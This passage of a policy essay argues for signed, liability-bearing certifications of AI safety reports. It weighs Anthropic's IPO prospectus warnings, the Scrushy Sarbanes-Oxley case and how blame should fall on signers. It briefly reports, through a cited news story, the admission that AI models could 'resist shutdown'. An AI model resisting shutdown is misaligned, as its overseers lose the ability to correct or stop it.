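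Lawyers may also make a signed document less informative. Anthropic's prospectus is a useful comparison because the company can face liability for what it tells investors. The website The State of AI argues that this liability makes the prospectus's warnings more meaningful than earlier talk of existential risk, which had helped Anthropic's brand. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports alarming admissions, including that models could "resist shutdown". But Mowshowitz found that much of the prospectus was repetitive boilerplate and that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, in the passive voice. Liability seems to encourage a company to mention every danger and describe few of them precisely. Requiring numbers in a certificate would leave less room for such vagueness.

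A signature doesn't prove what the signer knew, so officials would still need drafts, messages and witnesses. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the founder of the health company HealthSouth and the first chief executive tried under Sarbanes-Oxley, although several of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud.

The most serious risk of certification is that it punishes the wrong people. A chief executive could make the head of safety sign and then blame them, or careful people could refuse the job. The law should make the chief executive sign the whole report and let specialists certify only their own parts and attach any doubts. It should punish false statements only if the signer knew they were false or recklessly ignored the evidence, and protect anyone who promptly corrects an honest mistake. If a specialist refuses to sign, the developer should have to tell the supervisor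 within a day, so that officials can ask why before the model's release.
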